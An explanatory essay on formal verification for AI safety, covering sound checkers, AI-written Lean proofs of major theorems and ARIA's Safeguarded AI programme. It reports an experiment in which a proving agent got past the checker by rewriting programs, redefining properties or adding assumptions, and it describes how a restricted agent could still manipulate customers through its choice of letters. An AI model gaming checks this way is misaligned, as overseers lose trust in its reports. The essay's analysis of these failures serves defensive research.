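"Every" includes provers with unlimited computing power that know how the checker works. The model's own success, however, is an average over inputs from some distribution. If the checker accepts the model's answers with probability β on that distribution, then at least β − s of those answers are correct. With β = 95% and s = 1%, at least 94% are correct.

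A held-out test can also establish average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer can be trusted. The checker does, if s is small enough. When s = 1%, the checker can still accept up to 1% of the answers from a model that is always wrong, and every accepted answer will be false. In the divisor example, s is zero, so the checker accepts no false answers.

This method requires a definition of a correct answer, and the proof covers only what that definition says. A program proven to sort a list could still send the list to a stranger. To prevent this, the user would need a broader specification or a guard that controls the program's network access.

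Most advice has no such definition, so a person has to judge the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts Amit and colleagues' fixed checker with a human reviewer, who may make mistakes. A sound checker rejects false claims however the model presents them, but a model may persuade a person with a bad argument.

### Can anyone specify that an AI won't exploit people?

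Ammann wants to use guaranteed safe AI for systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He objects that supporters use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, even though they base its importance on the dangers of general AI.

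Another critic, who broadly agrees with him, asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. The simplest sound model of a reader allows any reaction to any message, so almost no email would pass, just as almost no advice would. More emails could pass only if the model ruled out some reactions, and no known law of psychology justifies doing that for every reader and every message.

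Supporters answer by restricting the AI's outputs and its contact with people, so that they don't need a model of human psychology. Ammann would exclude chatbots and have a contained system produce outputs a verifier can check, ideally with a proof that the solution is unique. One supporter would let the system influence people's minds only by achieving goals those people had agreed on in advance. A critic replied that this would still let a malicious system manipulate people indirectly.

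An agent that can only choose among five approved letters can't invent a threat or argue with a customer. But it could still send the harshest letter to the customers most likely to panic, and no single letter would break a rule. Each choice carries up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so 10,000 letters could carry about 23,000 bits, roughly a page or two of text. Limiting each output therefore doesn't keep the agent's total influence small. A stricter limit, such as a fixed rule for who gets which letter, would solve this but leave the agent with nothing to decide.

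The critic who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions. Ammann says that a larger number of valuable domains are suitable than one might think, but doesn't give a fraction. CaMeL's benchmark results don't give one either, because its policies restrict where data goes but don't stop the agent from writing misleading text. A commenter on David Dalrymple's programme at ARIA described it as aiming for 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He doubted that this would be enough to persuade developers to adopt it voluntarily, and thought it would probably need worldwide enforcement.

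## Do cheap machine-written proofs remove the obstacle?

Cost was another reason to doubt that developers would adopt these methods. The proof of seL4's C code took about nine times as much work as building the kernel, and few organisations would pay for that much work on ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says formal verification has been "a bit of a fringe pursuit" for most of its history, but expects AI to bring it into mainstream software engineering.

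AI agents can reduce the work of writing proofs, and nobody has to trust them because the theorem prover checks every proof they propose. A bad attempt wastes computing time but can't produce a false theorem.

### Two very long proofs in mathematics

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line:

for all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n: if n > 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

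Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. Mathematicians expected to need years to translate it into Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, one mathematician had a five-year grant to do this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in 11 days in 2026, with occasional instructions from one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on.

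Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run in which 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as in the first run. At the price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that is about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. But the team gave them 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The second run is a better guide to the cost of redoing a proof than to the cost of a first one. That cost matters too, because any change to verified software can break some of its proofs.

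The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of agents translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors, four of them core, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

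| Project | People | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 1 researcher directing | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat, second run | None directing | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |
| Finite simple groups | 31 contributors | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

For comparison, seL4's proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines by 2014. Line counts are a rough measure, because lines in different provers aren't equivalent and the two Fermat runs differ sevenfold in length for the same theorem, but proof length alone is no longer a barrier.

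Both projects began with a statement that mathematicians had already settled. For Fermat, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement the agents proved matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The statement of the classification takes more care to read because it relies on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

Writing the proofs also exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Axiom found many small ones, including missing hypotheses, and 34 that it considered noteworthy. A theorem with a missing hypothesis may be false, in which case no agent can prove it. Proof attempts can expose a faulty specification in the same way, but only if the program doesn't satisfy it. A specification that is too weak doesn't block the proof, and usually makes it easier.

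### What agents have verified in software

Writing small programs with proofs of correctness is now nearly routine for language models. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) asked models to write Lean programs for 423 specifications and prove that each program met its specification. GPT-5.4 solved 95% when allowed up to 50 attempts and searches for each. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests drawn from modern code.

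Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, attempted to build a whole stack by directing five long-running AI agents on consumer subscriptions for five weeks. The agents spent most of that time on pure mathematics and built the stack in the last seven days. The stack includes a compiler from a small structured language to a small instruction set, a program that switches between tasks, and a design for a RISC-V processor, which he submitted for manufacture. The compiler and its proofs take about 5,000 lines of Lean, and the task-switcher and applications take 11,000. The total is about 22,000 lines, roughly a twentieth of the seL4 total, for a much simpler system.

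In this stack, Lean checks the software and checks that the parts of the hardware design it generates match the specification. Below that, automatic solvers check that successive versions of the circuit are equivalent, because no general tool existed for bringing such circuit descriptions into Lean. Agents also wrote much of the processor directly. The first version he submitted had 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, and only 288 came from definitions that Lean had checked. The manufacturer expects to deliver the first chips in May 2027, so nobody has yet compared the proofs with a physical processor.

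Hickey, an expert who once built a theorem prover, worked for about 37 hours during a measured period of just under five days. He read no proofs and spent his time on designs and on the statements to be proved. His records aren't enough to establish a cost per theorem. He calculated how much verification added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the figure the same day, after another run changed it by a factor of 52.

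His method includes a way to make specifications easier to read. Along with a program that satisfies its specification S, the agents supply a simpler statement S′ and prove:

S → S′

Someone who understands only S′ can still rely on it, because anything that satisfies S also satisfies S′. For example, S might describe every step a scheduler takes, while S′ requires only that each task runs within ten turns. The proof guarantees that S′ requires nothing beyond what S does, but the reader has to notice if S′ leaves out something they need.

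A set of verified systems still wouldn't automatically form a larger verified stack. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that AI has made proofs abundant, but that the verified results remain isolated from one another in different provers and languages. The seL4 team had this problem when they could not combine their theorem with CompCert's. AI agents may help translate between provers, but someone has to check that each translation means the same thing as the original.

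### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme she now directs, that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as machines take over the proofs. An experiment by Shuvendu Lahiri at Microsoft Research shows how easily an agent can exploit this reliance on specs and assumptions.

In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) wanted to check ordinary Python programs, which most verification tools can't handle. He took 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, with a median length of seven lines, and paired each with a property it was supposed to satisfy. In one test, an agent had to write a version of each program in the verification language Dafny and prove that this version satisfied the property. The agent did this for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones.

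Dafny worked correctly in the false successes. The agent rewrote the program in 57% of them, changed the meaning of the property through its own definitions in 35%, and assumed something it needed in 8%. Changing the statement was often the easiest way to get a proof.

Lahiri then split the work into stages. A language model first writes down how the Python libraries behave and which inputs the documentation allows, before it receives the property. It translates the program, quoting the Python source beside each translated line. Software then freezes all of this, and the agent may add only proof steps. To show that a program is wrong, the agent must prove that the property fails on a particular input, because failing to find a proof isn't evidence of a bug.

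With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts (92%) were right. A language model that judged the programs without any proof was right 72% of the time. Staging helps a lot, but 92% is well below the 99.99% that Lahiri would like, and these programs are tiny. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5 mini, for example, produced proofs for 56 correct programs and 38 buggy ones.

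One of the remaining errors concerns a program that should return the largest number in a list. In simplified form, the buggy version is:

    def max_element(l):
        m = l[0]
        for x in l:
            if x > m: m = x
        return m + 1

The property was `result == max(l)`, where `max` is Python's built-in function. Dafny needed a definition of that function, and the model wrote one by copying the buggy program's own loop. In outline:

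    Max(l, m) = m + 1                               if l is empty
    Max(l, m) = Max(rest of l, larger of m and l[0])   otherwise

For the list [3, 7, 5], starting with m = 3, this definition gives 8, and so does the program. The two agree on every other non-empty list too, so the theorem "the program returns Max" is true, and the proof is correct. But Python's `max` returns 7. Freezing the definition didn't help, because the definition was already wrong when the software froze it.

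The remedy is to test the specification itself. Lahiri calls the work of turning what people mean into formal statements intent formalization, and in another 2026 paper he describes it as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents. A good specification should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. For [3, 7, 5], some candidates do this better than others:

| Specification | Accepts 7 | Accepts 8 | Accepts 5 |
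|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least as large as every element | Yes | Yes | No |
| The result is in the list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both of the above | Yes | No | No |
| The result equals the faulty Max | No | Yes | No |

A single example exposes the faulty definition and shows that each of the first two rules is too weak on its own. Reading the two rules together is enough to see that they define the largest element exactly. Tools can check for such faults on a larger scale by running a specification against many correct and deliberately broken programs. The experiment didn't check the library definitions this way.

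Other errors depended on what a program was meant to do, which a proof cannot settle. One program's documentation specifies that it returns 2ⁿ modulo p, but not whether p may be negative. The system found a genuine violation with p = −1, which counted as an error because the author had probably meant p to be positive. Another error was in the benchmark itself. Someone had labelled a program buggy because it failed on a negative number, but the documentation allowed only non-negative ones, so the system was right.

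Testing a specification requires a candidate specification and examples whose answers people know. For a pedestrian detector, engineers have plenty of labelled images but no candidate definition of a pedestrian. An agent could write thousands of definitions and discard those that disagree with the labels. But the remaining definitions, much like a trained network, would agree with the examples and might still be wrong elsewhere.

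Machine-written proofs help most with the ordinary software around a learned component. People can write specifications for the guards, certificate checkers and interpreters that contain an agent, and until recently a small team might have spent years proving one of these programs correct. AI could also find better arguments about the networks themselves, but the largest networks are still far beyond what any verifier can cover.

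### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how one group of supporters responded as proofs became easier to produce. ARIA has backed the programme with £59 million, according to its *Funded projects*. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, initially led it. According to Ammann, the original thesis in early 2024 was that the programme would demonstrate useful AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as critical infrastructure, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

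The plan had three parts: tools for writing and checking models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had each exceeded his expectations. He now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills without special funding, and thought it more likely than not that no team would win the next round of the competition. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside into the tools.

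Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. The 2026 thesis centres on tools that would let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems. Cybersecurity comes first, because attacks are becoming more capable and because HACMS had already shown that verified components can withstand skilled attackers. Dalrymple had suggested, for example, a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control.

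The first reason is that AI improved faster than expected, and the second is political. The programme didn't abandon gatekeepers because learned agents had proved impossible to verify or because a gatekeeper had failed in a trial. Still, with the programme due to end in 2027, its leaders chose first applications where specifications are easiest to write. A verified firewall also protects against an attacking AI without any proof about that AI, just as a guard on a car's controls works for every policy.

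The change also makes the programme more dependent on good specifications. Dalrymple argued that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than feedback from tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true when the AI can't change the statement being proved, but the agent in Lahiri's first test could, and it got past the checker almost every time. ARIA is funding work to help people write and audit specifications. Ammann lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI systems they don't fully trust.

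Learned components remain part of the programme. In late 2026, ARIA listed active projects on certifying AI agents and on verified machine learning, while Kosoy's project on learning theory had closed. Ammann also wants to verify systems in which a neural network controls a power grid. Proving directly that such a network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, so one proposal is to train a second network as a Lyapunov function for the grid. AI would find the function, which is the hard part, and a small trusted checker would confirm that its value falls throughout the permitted range of states. Engineers would still have to supply a sound model of the grid and specify which states count as normal, which is easier for a grid than for a conversation.
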